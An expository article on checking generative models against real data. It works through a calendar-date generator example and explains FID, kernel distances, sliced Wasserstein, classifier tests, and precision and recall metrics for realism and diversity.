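# Checking generative models against real data: realism, precision and recall, and validity

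## What has to be checked before a generated sample can be believed?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new items resembling those in some collection. Image generators and chatbots are familiar examples, but the same methods also produce mammograms, protein structures, answers to opinion polls and hospital patient records. Much of this output is now used in place of real observations. Developers train diagnostic software on it, companies test their systems with it, and some social scientists survey language models instead of people. Anyone who uses it this way needs to know how closely it matches reality.

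Building and using such a model takes two steps. In the first, fitting, a developer adjusts the many numbers in a program until its output follows the same pattern as a set of real examples. In the second, drawing, the program turns random numbers into an item, usually a different one each time. In *Beyond Privacy* (2023), van Breugel and van der Schaar call the result "data-driven synthetic data", to distinguish it from data computed from hand-written equations.

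Fitting a generative model is an attempt to capture a distribution, which gives every possible item a probability. The real distribution is the process that real observations come from, and nobody ever sees all of it. A hospital may have thousands of scans, for example, but it can't see the whole process that determines which patients are scanned. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes the sequence: an unknown distribution, a finite number of observations from it, a model fitted to those observations, and samples from the model. The population an analyst cares about may have yet another distribution, for instance if its patients are in a different country. Errors can arise at any stage, and they may not be visible in the final samples.

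Any comparison with reality is therefore a comparison with a finite set of real samples, called the reference set. If the reference set is also the training data, a model that simply returned its training examples would score very well, so careful evaluators keep some real samples out of training. This held-out set helps them tell learning from copying. Images are also hard to compare directly, because shifting a photograph by one pixel changes a large part of the numbers in the file while the picture stays the same. Evaluators usually pass both the real and the generated samples through an encoder, a trained network that turns each item into a list of numbers, and compare the lists. The space in which those lists lie is called the feature space, and no comparison made there can reflect a property that the encoder drops.

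### Why an observation needs less

Someone who doubts a birth date in a registry can trace it back to a form, a clerk and a birth. In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) argues that data can be used as evidence only if they can be traced in this way, and that synthetic data cannot be, because they imitate observations without referring to anything.

Observed data are not always more accurate than generated data. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) trusted synthetic depth data over depth measured outdoors, because the outdoor measurements were unreliable. But errors in observed data have a right answer to look for. If a registry entry is dated 30 February, for example, it is a wrong record of some real day. A generated date does not record a real day at all,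 and this is easier to overlook when the date is a possible one, such as 14 March.

A user who cannot trace a generated sample to its source can rely only on how the generator relates to the real distribution. Tan and Zrnic (2026) state in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* that inference about the real distribution from generated samples is impossible without assumptions that connect the generated distribution to the real one. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that a generator built on bad assumptions can mislead even when it starts from real records, while a simulation built on dependable rules, such as those of a game or the law of gravity, can be reliable with hardly any collected data. For example, a program that contains the rules of the calendar needs no observed dates to avoid printing 30 February. Most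 modern generative models have no such rules written in, so someone has to check whether their output obeys them.

### Four claims

A person who calls generated samples "good" may be making any of four claims.

1. The sample looks real. People, or an instrument built for the purpose, cannot readily tell it from a real one.
2. The set of samples matches the real distribution. It contains the right kinds of item in the right proportions.
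3. Each instance is valid in its target domain, the part of the world whose instances the generator is there to produce. A generated computer program compiles, a generated date exists.
4. The samples can stand in for observations. A conclusion about the world that somebody draws from them is one that real data would have supported.

The claims get roughly stronger in order, because each needs evidence that the earlier ones do not supply, but the order is not strict. A date generator that only ever produced 1 January would be perfectly valid but would give no information about the year. A perfect match with the real distribution would guarantee validity, given that reality contains no invalid instances. A near match does not guarantee it, and finite data can show at most a near match.

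### A generator of calendar dates

An example that can be worked by hand shows how much the claims can differ. The real data are the 365 dates of a non-leap year, all equally likely. The generator draws a month and a day independently, each with exactly its correct frequency. January has a frequency of 31/365, April 30/365 and February 28/365. Days 1 to 28 occur in all twelve months, so each has a frequency of 12/365. The 29th and 30th occur in eleven months (11/365 each) and the 31st in seven (7/365). Tabulating the generated months and days separately will reveal no error, however many samples are drawn.

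The generator draws the month and the day independently, so the probability of each pair is the product of the two frequencies, and a table can list them all. For 1 January the product is 31/365 × 12/365, or 372 in 133,225, slightly more than the true probability of 1/365, or 365 in 133,225.

| Kind of date | How many | Generator, each (in 133,225) | Real, each (in 133,225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-day months, days 1–28 | 196 | 31 × 12 = 372 | 365 |
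| 30-day months, days 1–28 | 112 | 30 × 12 = 360 | 365 |
| February, days 1–28 | 28 | 28 × 12 = 336 | 365 |
| 31-day months, days 29 and 30 | 14 | 31 × 11 = 341 | 365 |
| 30-day months, days 29 and 30 | 8 | 30 × 11 = 330 | 365 |
| 31-day months, day 31 | 7 | 31 × 7 = 217 | 365 |
| 29 and 30 February | 2 | 28 × 11 = 308 | 0 |
| 31 February | 1 | 28 × 7 = 196 | 0 |
| 31 April, June, September, November | 4 | 30 × 7 = 210 | 0 |

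Taking the smaller of the two weights for each date and adding them up gives 130,201 out of 133,225, so the two distributions overlap by 97.7%. The last three rows add up to 308 + 308 + 196 + 840 = 1,652, which is 1.24% of all draws. The support of a distribution is the region where it can produce samples at all. The real support has 365 dates in it, while the generator's has 12 × 31 = 372 pairs. (The share of generated samples that fall inside the real support, here 98.76%, is what the literature calls precision.)

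An impossible date has the form of a date, so a reader skimming a column could easily miss it. Even a careful reader may never see one, because a batch of 50 draws has a 54% chance of containing none, and a batch of 100 has a 29% chance. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) makes the same point about a table in which every diploma corresponds to exactly one number of years of schooling. It argues that rare violations can be worse than frequent ones because they survive spot checks and show up later in whatever job relies on the column.

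Discarding the impossible dates makes every remaining instance valid, but it distorts the share of dates that fall on a 31st. Before the impossible dates were removed, 1.92% of draws fell on a 31st, exactly as in a real year. Afterwards, only 1,519 out of 131,573 do, or 1.15%, because most of the discarded draws were 31sts.

Whether the raw draws can be used in place of observations depends on the question. An analyst with only the generator's output would correctly estimate the share of dates that fall on a 31st, but would also conclude that 7.7% of 31sts fall in February, when none do.

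Whether 29 February is valid depends on the target domain. If the domain is the dates of this particular year, it is invalid. If the domain is the dates of any year, it is valid, although no real sample here contains it, and the share of impossible draws falls to 1,344 in 133,225, or 1.01%. The real data are the same either way, so we cannot tell from them which domain is the right one. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (Escudié, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Men with breast cancer might be missing from a set of records and would still be valid if a model generated them, whereas women with prostate cancer would not.

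### The same gap in present uses

Escudié and colleagues ran an experiment on patient records that resembles the date generator example. They fitted seven models to a table of one million cases from the German cancer registries. One model, PGM, reproduced the frequencies in each column almost exactly, yet 7.97% of its records paired a patient's sex with a cancer that this sex cannot have. The table also holds every diagnosis code twice, once in full and once cut to three characters, and the two disagreed in 93.48% of PGM's records. Comparing pairs of columns would have given some warning, since PGM ranked only in the middle of the seven models on that test. But TabDDPM ranked second, and 1.07% of its records still had mismatched codes.

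Medical images are harder to check because nobody can list the impossible ones. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration write that an image can look realistic and score well while containing an anatomically implausible structure. Their toolkit counts violated constraints, but in the demonstration on tissue images, the constraints were ranges of brightness, colour and similar features taken from the patient images. A value outside a range is unusual compared with those images, but neither a value inside a range nor one outside it shows whether the tissue could exist. Kahaki and colleagues accordingly do not claim that the datasets they scored are clinically valid.

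Synthetic images can also be useful without looking fully real. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), some synthetic images were distinguishable from real ones, but models trained only on synthetic images still worked on real data for certain tasks, including recognising pneumonia and retinal detachment. The reliability of their predicted probabilities varied by task. More worryingly, expert review of the generated Doppler ultrasound images, which show blood flow, found that components that each looked plausible did not necessarily make physiological sense together as one case.

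The closest parallel is in survey research. In "silicon sampling", researchers have a language model answer a questionnaire as a person of a given age, sex and so on, and treat the answers as a synthetic population. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested this on two surveys of US residents, with 100 questions from each. One baseline draws each answer independently, with the frequency found among the human respondents, so it works like the date generator but with a hundred columns instead of two. It matches the humans on each question, but its respondents' full sets of answers do not match those of real people. The hardest-to-match humans were 16% farther from the nearest generated respondent than from the nearest other human on one survey, and 25% farther on the other. All six language models did worse than this baseline in the main settings,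 although a few stronger models and fuller prompts equaled or slightly beat it.

Treating such answers as real can lead an analyst to wrong conclusions that the usual statistics don't reveal. Tan and Zrnic looked at questions that ask Americans how warmly they feel towards various groups on a scale from 0 to 100. When they computed confidence intervals from language-model answers as if people had given them, the intervals were too narrow and so far off centre that they missed the true averages. Generating more answers would have narrowed the intervals further around the wrong number.

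Using generated samples as test data also involves the fourth claim, though less obviously, because a test result is a conclusion about how a system will behave in use. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) lists system testing among the uses of synthetic tables and warns that records can break domain rules even when the table as a whole resembles the real one. For example, if a generated record contains the date 30 February, a booking system should reject it, but a careless tester would log the rejection as a failure.

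Developers of customer-service agents often test them against a second language model that plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated customers, all using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to be more cooperative and to volunteer information early. With four simulators specially trained to imitate users, the agent did worse than it had with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-play instructions. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

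## How is the distance between generated and real data measured?

Most published evaluations of generative models test whether a set of samples matches the real distribution. They report a distance, a number that should be zero when the two distributions are identical and grow as they become more different. Evaluators have to estimate the distance from generated and real samples, because they cannot calculate how probable a given item is under the real distribution or under many generators.

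An encoder maps the reference set and the generated set to two clouds of points in the feature space. The evaluator then summarises each cloud with statistics and computes the distance between the summaries. This procedure can use any encoder and any distance, and the result depends heavily on both.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common distance for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to score generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators. They passed 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and used the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer as each image's features.

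Their reasoning starts from a fact about averages. Two distributions are identical if and only if they agree on the average of every function in a rich enough family, and powers and products of the features make up such a family. Averaging the features themselves gives the mean. Averaging their squares and pairwise products gives the covariance, which records how widely each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Cubes would add skewness, or lopsidedness, and higher powers would add finer detail. Heusel and colleagues stopped at the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". They then treated each cloud as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that its mean and covariance describe completely, and took the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians:

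FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the real and generated features, each a list of 2,048 numbers, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, each 2,048 by 2,048. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means. In the second term, the power ½ is a matrix square root, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. This term is zero when the two covariances are equal and grows as the spreads or correlations diverge. The sum of the two terms is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one Gaussian into the other.

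With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated feature has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The date generator needs no encoder, because the month and day numbers can serve as the two features. Its means and variances match those of real dates exactly, but its covariance is 0, while that of real dates is 0.36 because February is short and comes early in the year. The variances of the month and day are 11.9 and 77.4, so the distance is 0.36² / (11.9 + 77.4), or about 0.0015. A generator that printed every day number 0.04 too high would score about the same. The distance is this small even though 1.24% of the generated dates do not exist.

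Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and scattered black and white pixels, and by replacing some faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every increase in each kind of damage. This is good evidence that FID can rank degrees of the same fault, but weaker evidence that it can compare generators with different faults.

### What the mean and covariance leave out

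Suppose the real feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a generator produces only the values +1 and −1, each half the time. The generated values also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero. Yet the generator never produces anything near 0, where real values are most common.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for every distribution with any spread there is a different one with the same mean and covariance. Chen also adjusted 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of real ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs held out from the reference set scored 58.6. The real photographs scored worse largely because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features accurately,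 and the noise images had been optimised to avoid that error.

Such noise doesn't arise by accident, but matching these particular statistics is now an ordinary training method. Developers can tune a generator directly on FID, as Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) do in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. FID can also give misleading results on untouched photographs. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) compared ImageNet pictures of dogs with pictures of other things. FID gave a larger distance between two sets of non-dog pictures than between dogs and non-dogs. The three other distances tested in the same feature space got the order right, so the encoder did not cause the error.

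### Kernel distances

One alternative, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of real points, plus the average between pairs of generated points, minus twice the average between a real and a generated point. If the real and generated points come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

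The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to Inception features. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) chose the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where x and y are two lists of features, x·y is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and d is the number of features. KID does not assume that the features are Gaussian. They point out that Inception features could not be Gaussian anyway, since they are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero.

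With one feature, multiplying out the cube shows that KID equals three times the squared difference between the means, plus three times the squared difference between the average squares, plus the squared difference between the average cubes. In the example with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5, this comes to 0.75 + 6.75 + 12.25 = 19.75. KID therefore adds skewness to the mean and variance that FID compares, but no higher moments. The generator of +1 and −1 matches the normal distribution in all three, so its KID is zero too. KID and FID use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly.

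A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), removes this limit. It responds to differences in every power, so its MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. CMMD, a newer distance for images, uses this kernel on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. The evaluator must choose the bandwidth σ, which sets how close two points must be to count as similar. With σ = 1, the squared MMD between the standard normal and the ±1 generator is 0.044. With σ = 10, it drops below 10⁻⁸, because all the points count as similar. A very small σ also fails, because no two points count as similar. Bischoff and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sets. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for scoring synthetic radiology images, averages over several bandwidths derived from that median to detect differences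 at more than one scale.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, like reshaping a pile of earth. In one dimension, the best plan is to sort both sets of samples and match them in order. If the real values are 1, 4 and 2 and the generated values are 3, 2 and 6, the pairs are 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 4 with 6. The squared gaps are 1, 1 and 4, so the squared distance is their average, 2. FID applies the same kind of distance to the fitted Gaussians instead of the samples themselves.

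Sorting finds the best transport plan only in one dimension. With thousands of features, the best plan takes a lot of computation to find, and the estimated distance converges very slowly as the sample grows. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this by projecting every point onto a random line through the feature space, computing the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and averaging the results over many such lines. The average over all directions is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

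*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a replacement for FID, with the values multiplied by a constant so that they look familiar. In the paper's tests on small ImageNet images, MIND reliably separated a model's output from real images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. MMD did about as well as MIND at ordering training checkpoints and at detecting small perturbations. MIND's clearer advantage over MMD is that sorting takes less time and memory than comparing every pair of points.

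A sliced distance can miss a difference that doesn't show up along most directions. Bischoff and colleagues tested this with two Gaussians that were identical except for a shift in a single feature. As they raised the number of features to 1,000, the sliced distance stopped detecting the shift, because a random line in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any one feature's axis. MMD with a fixed bandwidth also failed to detect it.

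### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test that uses a classifier to compare generated and real data. The evaluator labels the real samples 0 and the generated samples 1, mixes them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the accuracy on n test samples varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). An accuracy of 53% on 1,000 test samples is about two standard deviations above chance.

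The classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than the other numbers, and its confidence on individual samples shows where the two sets differ. On the date generator, the best possible classifier would label a date "generated" whenever the generator gives it more probability than the calendar does. It would be right 51.1% of the time, because the two distributions overlap by 97.7%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test, even an evaluator with this classifier would need about 12,000 test dates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Someone who knows the calendar would see an impossible date after about 81 draws from the generator on average.

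In practice nobody has the perfect classifier. Bischoff and colleagues constructed a case in which the best achievable accuracy was 65%, but a network trained on too few samples or built with too few units scored about 50%, as if the distributions were identical. A developer can therefore get a good result by training a poor classifier. The opposite problem arises with complex data. For two models that generated images of the handwritten digit 1, the classifier's accuracy was 100%, although one model's images looked clearly better than the other's. An accuracy of 100% may only mean that some detail distinguishes the generated samples from real ones.

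The table gives the exact values for the two one-feature examples, with no sampling error. In both, the real data follow a standard normal distribution.

| Distance | What it compares | Generated: normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1.5 | Generated: +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | mean and covariance | 0.5 | 0 |
| KID's cubic kernel | averages up to the third power | 19.75 | 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | all powers, at one scale | 0.062 | 0.044 |
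| Squared Wasserstein | sorted values | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Best possible classifier | any difference in probability | 62% accuracy | 100% accuracy |

The Wasserstein and Fréchet values agree in the first example because both distributions really are Gaussian.

These distances can also disagree on real problems. Bischoff and colleagues scored two generators of chest X-rays. FID, MMD and the sliced distance were small between one generator's output and the real images, but a classifier could tell the two apart with high accuracy. On a set of monkeys' decision times, the classifier could not distinguish one model's output from the data, but MMD and the sliced distance showed a gap. Bischoff and colleagues recommend using several distances, which seems right, although the evaluator must still decide which disagreements matter.

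### How the number of samples changes the score

An estimate of FID is too high on average, even for a perfect generator. Two finite samples from the same distribution have slightly different means and covariances, and any such difference makes the FID positive. In the date example, the mean term alone adds about 89.3/n to the distance between a sample of n real dates and the true calendar. For 1,000 dates this is 0.089, about 60 times the actual distance between the faulty generator and the calendar.

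The problem is worse with 2,048 features. Berthet and colleagues note that an estimated covariance matrix cannot have full rank with 2,048 samples or fewer, so some directions in the feature space appear to have no spread. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the FID was about 8.1 at 10,000 images and still falling as they used more.

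Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored random subsets of real ImageNet training images as though a model had generated them, comparing them with the mean and covariance of the full training set of 1.2 million images.

| Real images scored | FID |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 |

Multiplying each score by its number of images gives roughly 41,000, so the score is almost entirely an effect of sample size. Extending the pattern to an unlimited sample gives a value close to zero, as it should for images from the same collection. Vashist and colleagues also conclude that a low FID does not show that a model has learned the full distribution, because a small subset can match the mean and covariance of the whole. This is a fair warning about models that copy, since a program that returned 50,000 training images would score 0.85.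 But a random subset is not missing any large part of the real variety, so the experiment does not show that FID overlooks such gaps.

Comparing models at the same sample size reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the size of the error depends on the generator. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed two distributions in 2,048 dimensions that FID reliably ranks in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples. Repeated estimates agree closely but are all far off, so a small error bar does not show that the score is accurate. Bińkowski and colleagues also prove that FID has no unbiased estimator. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, reduce the bias to a very small amount by extrapolating the score to an infinite sample.

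KID and the usual MMD estimate are unbiased at any sample size, but they may still miss real differences when samples are small. In Chen's simulations with 100 samples of 100 features each, KID detected reductions in spread of up to 25% in fewer than a quarter of the trials.

The distance between two sets of real data gives a scale for judging a generator's score. Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's validation images, which are real photographs outside the training set, have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. Many recent generators have reported FIDs of 1.5 or less, although people can still tell their images from photographs. A generator can score lower than real photographs without its images being more realistic, possibly because it matches the training set's mean and covariance more closely than new photographs do.

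### Why one number cannot identify the fault

In the earlier single-feature example, the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with the correct mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves out much of the real variety. One with the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1.5 produces too many values that are rare in reality. A third has the correct standard deviation but a mean of 0.5. All three have a Fréchet distance of 0.25 from the real data.

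On large image sets, too, an FID score does not show what kind of error produced it. Using only real photographs, Vashist and colleagues removed half of the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the scored set, and FID rose from 0.76 to 7.80. When they kept every category but drew half the images from just 100 of them, it rose to 7.72. The score alone could not distinguish these two cases from each other, or from a generator with full variety and slightly blurred pictures. In the same study, an older generator called BigGAN scored 6.67 and the one-step version of a newer one, IMM, scored 8.11, but the scores do not show that IMM's pictures looked more varied.

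FID, KID, MMD and the sliced distance are also symmetric, so swapping the real and generated sets leaves the value unchanged. They measure the size of the mismatch but don't show whether the generated set contains things that the real set lacks, or the reverse.

Chen's proposed replacement for FID includes a signed score that compares how tightly the points cluster within each set. He tested it on an image generator with a setting called guidance, which makes pictures more typical of their category but less varied. As he increased guidance, the score moved from "too spread out" to "not spread out enough". The score works when one fault dominates, but a generator that skipped half the categories and also produced some wildly unrealistic images could have about the right overall spread. Many evaluators therefore measure the two faults separately, as precision and recall.

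## How do precision and recall separate realism from diversity?

One generator of face photographs might produce only sharp pictures of men, and another might produce blurred pictures of men and women. The first lacks diversity and the second lacks fidelity, but Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019) point out in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* that their FIDs may be equal. Precision and recall would distinguish them. Precision is the share of generated samples that lie inside the support of the real distribution, and recall is the share of real samples that lie inside the support of the generated distribution. The men-only generator has high precision and low recall, and the blurry one has low precision and high recall.

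Evaluators have to estimate both supports from samples, and the methods in use differ mainly in how they do it.

### The 2018 definition

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, brought the two terms into the evaluation of modern image generators. Call the real distribution P and the generated one Q. By their definition, Q has precision α at recall β if there is a distribution μ for which

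P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

μ is a part that the two distributions share, ν_P is what the generator misses, and ν_Q is what it adds. There are usually many possible choices of μ, and each gives a different pair of precision and recall values. For instance, if both distributions contain the same items in different proportions, the mismatch can be described equally well as the generator making too few of some items or too many of others. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore keep all the best pairs, which form a curve.

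When the possible items can be listed, each point on the curve comes from a sum over the list, for some positive number λ:

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

The date generator, which draws month and day independently, gives these values:

| λ | Precision α | Recall β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.595 | 59.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1.019 | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The first row is the share of the generator's output that could be used to rebuild a real year in its true proportions. The generator makes each 31st only 217/365 as often as it should, so the 31sts run out once the rebuilt year has used 59.5% of the output. The middle row is the overlap between the two distributions. The last row has the highest precision the generator can reach, 98.76%, because the other 1.24% of its dates do not exist.

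Simon and colleagues extended the curve to distributions whose items cannot be listed. They proved that α(λ) equals λ times the share of real samples that the best possible classifier labels "generated", plus the share of generated samples that it labels "real". On the dates, at λ = 1, the two error rates add up to 97.7%, which is equivalent to the classifier's accuracy of 51.1%. An evaluator can therefore estimate the curve by training a classifier. If that classifier is worse than the best possible one, it makes more errors, and the estimates of precision and recall will be too high.

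Sajjadi and colleagues used a simpler method. They pooled the Inception features of real and generated images, divided the pool into 20 clusters, and compared the share of each set that fell in each cluster. In one test, the real set contained five of the ten categories in CIFAR-10. One "generated" set contained four of those five, and another contained all five plus an extra one. The two had similar FIDs, but their precision-recall curves distinguished them, because the missing category lowered recall and the extra one lowered precision. In another test, two generators trained on handwritten digits both had an FID of 49. One drew some of the digits well, and the other drew all of them badly. The first had higher precision up to a recall of about 0.6, and the second had higher precision beyond that.

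A curve is awkward to report for hundreds of models, so Sajjadi and colleagues reduced each curve to two weighted averages, F₈, which leans heavily towards recall, and F₁/₈, which leans towards precision. According to Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, practitioners have preferred single values of precision and recall to the whole curve because they are simple and easy to interpret. These values are the curve's two extremes, which for the dates are a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 100%. However, both values can be 1 for two quite different distributions, as long as the distributions have the same support.

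The 2018 clustering method has trouble when many generated samples lie close together. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) found this in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* by varying truncation, which trades variety for quality by keeping a generator's random inputs close to their average. Relaxing truncation should have lowered precision and raised recall, but the clustering method's scores for both rose. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain that thousands of nearly identical generated images can fill a cluster that contains no real images, which lowers precision even if each image is good. Using fewer clusters reduces this problem but makes recall too high.

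### Balls around the samples

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the clusters with a separate estimate of each support. Their method has four steps.

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated samples and pass them through an encoder, which gives a set of real points Φr and a set of generated points Φg.
2. Around each real point, draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real points. The balls together are the estimated support of the real data.
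3. Count the generated points that fall inside at least one of these balls. Their share is the precision.
4. Draw balls around the generated points in the same way and count the real points inside them. Their share is the recall.

A function f records whether a point φ is inside the estimated support of a set Φ:

f(φ, Φ) = 1 if ‖φ − φ′‖ ≤ ‖φ′ − NNₖ(φ′, Φ)‖ for at least one φ′ in Φ, and 0 otherwise

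NNₖ(φ′, Φ) is the k-th nearest neighbour of φ′ in Φ, so the right-hand side of the inequality is the radius of the ball around φ′. The two metrics are averages of f:

precision = (1/|Φg|) Σ f(φg, Φr), summed over the generated points φg

recall = (1/|Φr|) Σ f(φr, Φg), summed over the real points φr

For a small example, suppose the encoder produces a single number per sample and k is 1. The real samples are at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. Each one's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so their balls cover the intervals from −1 to 3 and from 5 to 9. The generated samples are at 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.6 and 4. All except the last lie in these intervals, so precision is 5/6. The generated samples' own balls cover the interval from −0.1 to 5.4, which contains only the real samples at 0, 1 and 2, so recall is 1/2. The generator has missed one of the two groups and produced one stray sample.

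The balls are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. Because real and generated samples are never pooled, a tight cluster of generated images does not change the balls around real samples, so truncation no longer causes a false drop in precision.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated samples, with k = 3. They encoded the samples with VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, though Inception features gave very similar results. A larger k makes the balls larger, which raises both scores. They chose 3 because it usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1 on the datasets and generators they tried.

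Later evaluations have departed from this recipe. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026), for instance, keeps k = 3 but uses Inception features and a stored batch of ImageNet images as the reference set. Vashist and colleagues describe a reference set of 10,000 real images as standard. Scores computed with different settings can't be compared, and changing k alone can make a model look poor or nearly perfect. For one recent generator, Vashist and colleagues measured a precision of 0.52 with k = 1, 0.78 with k = 3 and 0.99 with k = 50 on the same images.

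Even a perfect generator would score below 1 on precision and recall. When Vashist and colleagues scored 50,000 real ImageNet photographs against 10,000 others with k = 3, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.71. The balls around a finite set of photographs leave gaps, and some new photographs fall into them. In this setting, a model with a precision of 0.75 therefore does about as well as real photographs, and its score does not mean that a quarter of its images are bad.

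### What the two numbers reveal about image generators

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried their metric on StyleGAN, a generator of faces. At full truncation it had high precision and zero recall. As they relaxed the truncation, precision fell and recall rose. They also picked out four setups with different amounts of truncation and training:

| Setup | Images | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
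| A | very good, but alike in pose, colour and background | high | low | high (poor) |
| B | more varied, slightly less good | somewhat lower | higher | about the same as D |
| C | still more varied, with hats and sunglasses, but some faces distorted | lower again | higher still | clearly the best |
| D | as varied as C, but nearly all of low quality | much lower | about the same as C | about the same as B |

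B and D have almost the same FID, although it is hard to think of a use for which D would be better. The 2018 method did worse, because it rated B, C and D as nearly perfect and gave the lowest precision to A, which has the best pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose these setups as illustrations and judged the images themselves, so the comparison shows differences that FID can hide, but not how often precision agrees with other people's judgement.

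They also found that FID tends to improve with variety. Versions of StyleGAN with high recall had better FIDs than those with high precision, and the version with the highest recall set a new record for FID on that set of faces. But FID can still be good when a model misses variety, if the category has little of it to begin with. For instance, BigGAN had quite good FIDs on the ImageNet categories of lemons and broccoli, even though its recall on both was very low, which means that it missed much of the variation in the real photographs.

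Tests on real photographs are stronger evidence, because there the right answer is known. In their test of removing ImageNet categories from a set of real photographs, Vashist and colleagues also computed precision and recall, and they went on until only 100 categories were left:

| Categories left | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 7.80 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
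| 250 | 17.66 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 35.46 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Precision hardly changes and recall falls, as they should. But with a tenth of the categories left, recall is still half its starting value, because many photographs from the missing categories fall inside the balls around photographs from the remaining ones. Recall therefore can't be read as the share of categories left.

Recall also separates two sets with nearly the same FID, one with half the categories removed and one that kept them all but drew half its images from just 100 categories. In the second set, recall stayed at 0.71 and precision at 0.76. Both measures are defined by the support, which does not change when some categories are over-represented, so an evaluator who looked only at these two numbers would not notice the imbalance.

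Precision and recall also help explain the comparison between BigGAN and the one-step version of IMM, in which BigGAN had the better FID. Vashist and colleagues measured both metrics with k = 1 on features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. Precision was similar, at 0.12 for BigGAN and 0.09 for IMM, but recall was 0.06 for BigGAN and 0.38 for IMM, consistent with the greater variety of IMM's pictures.

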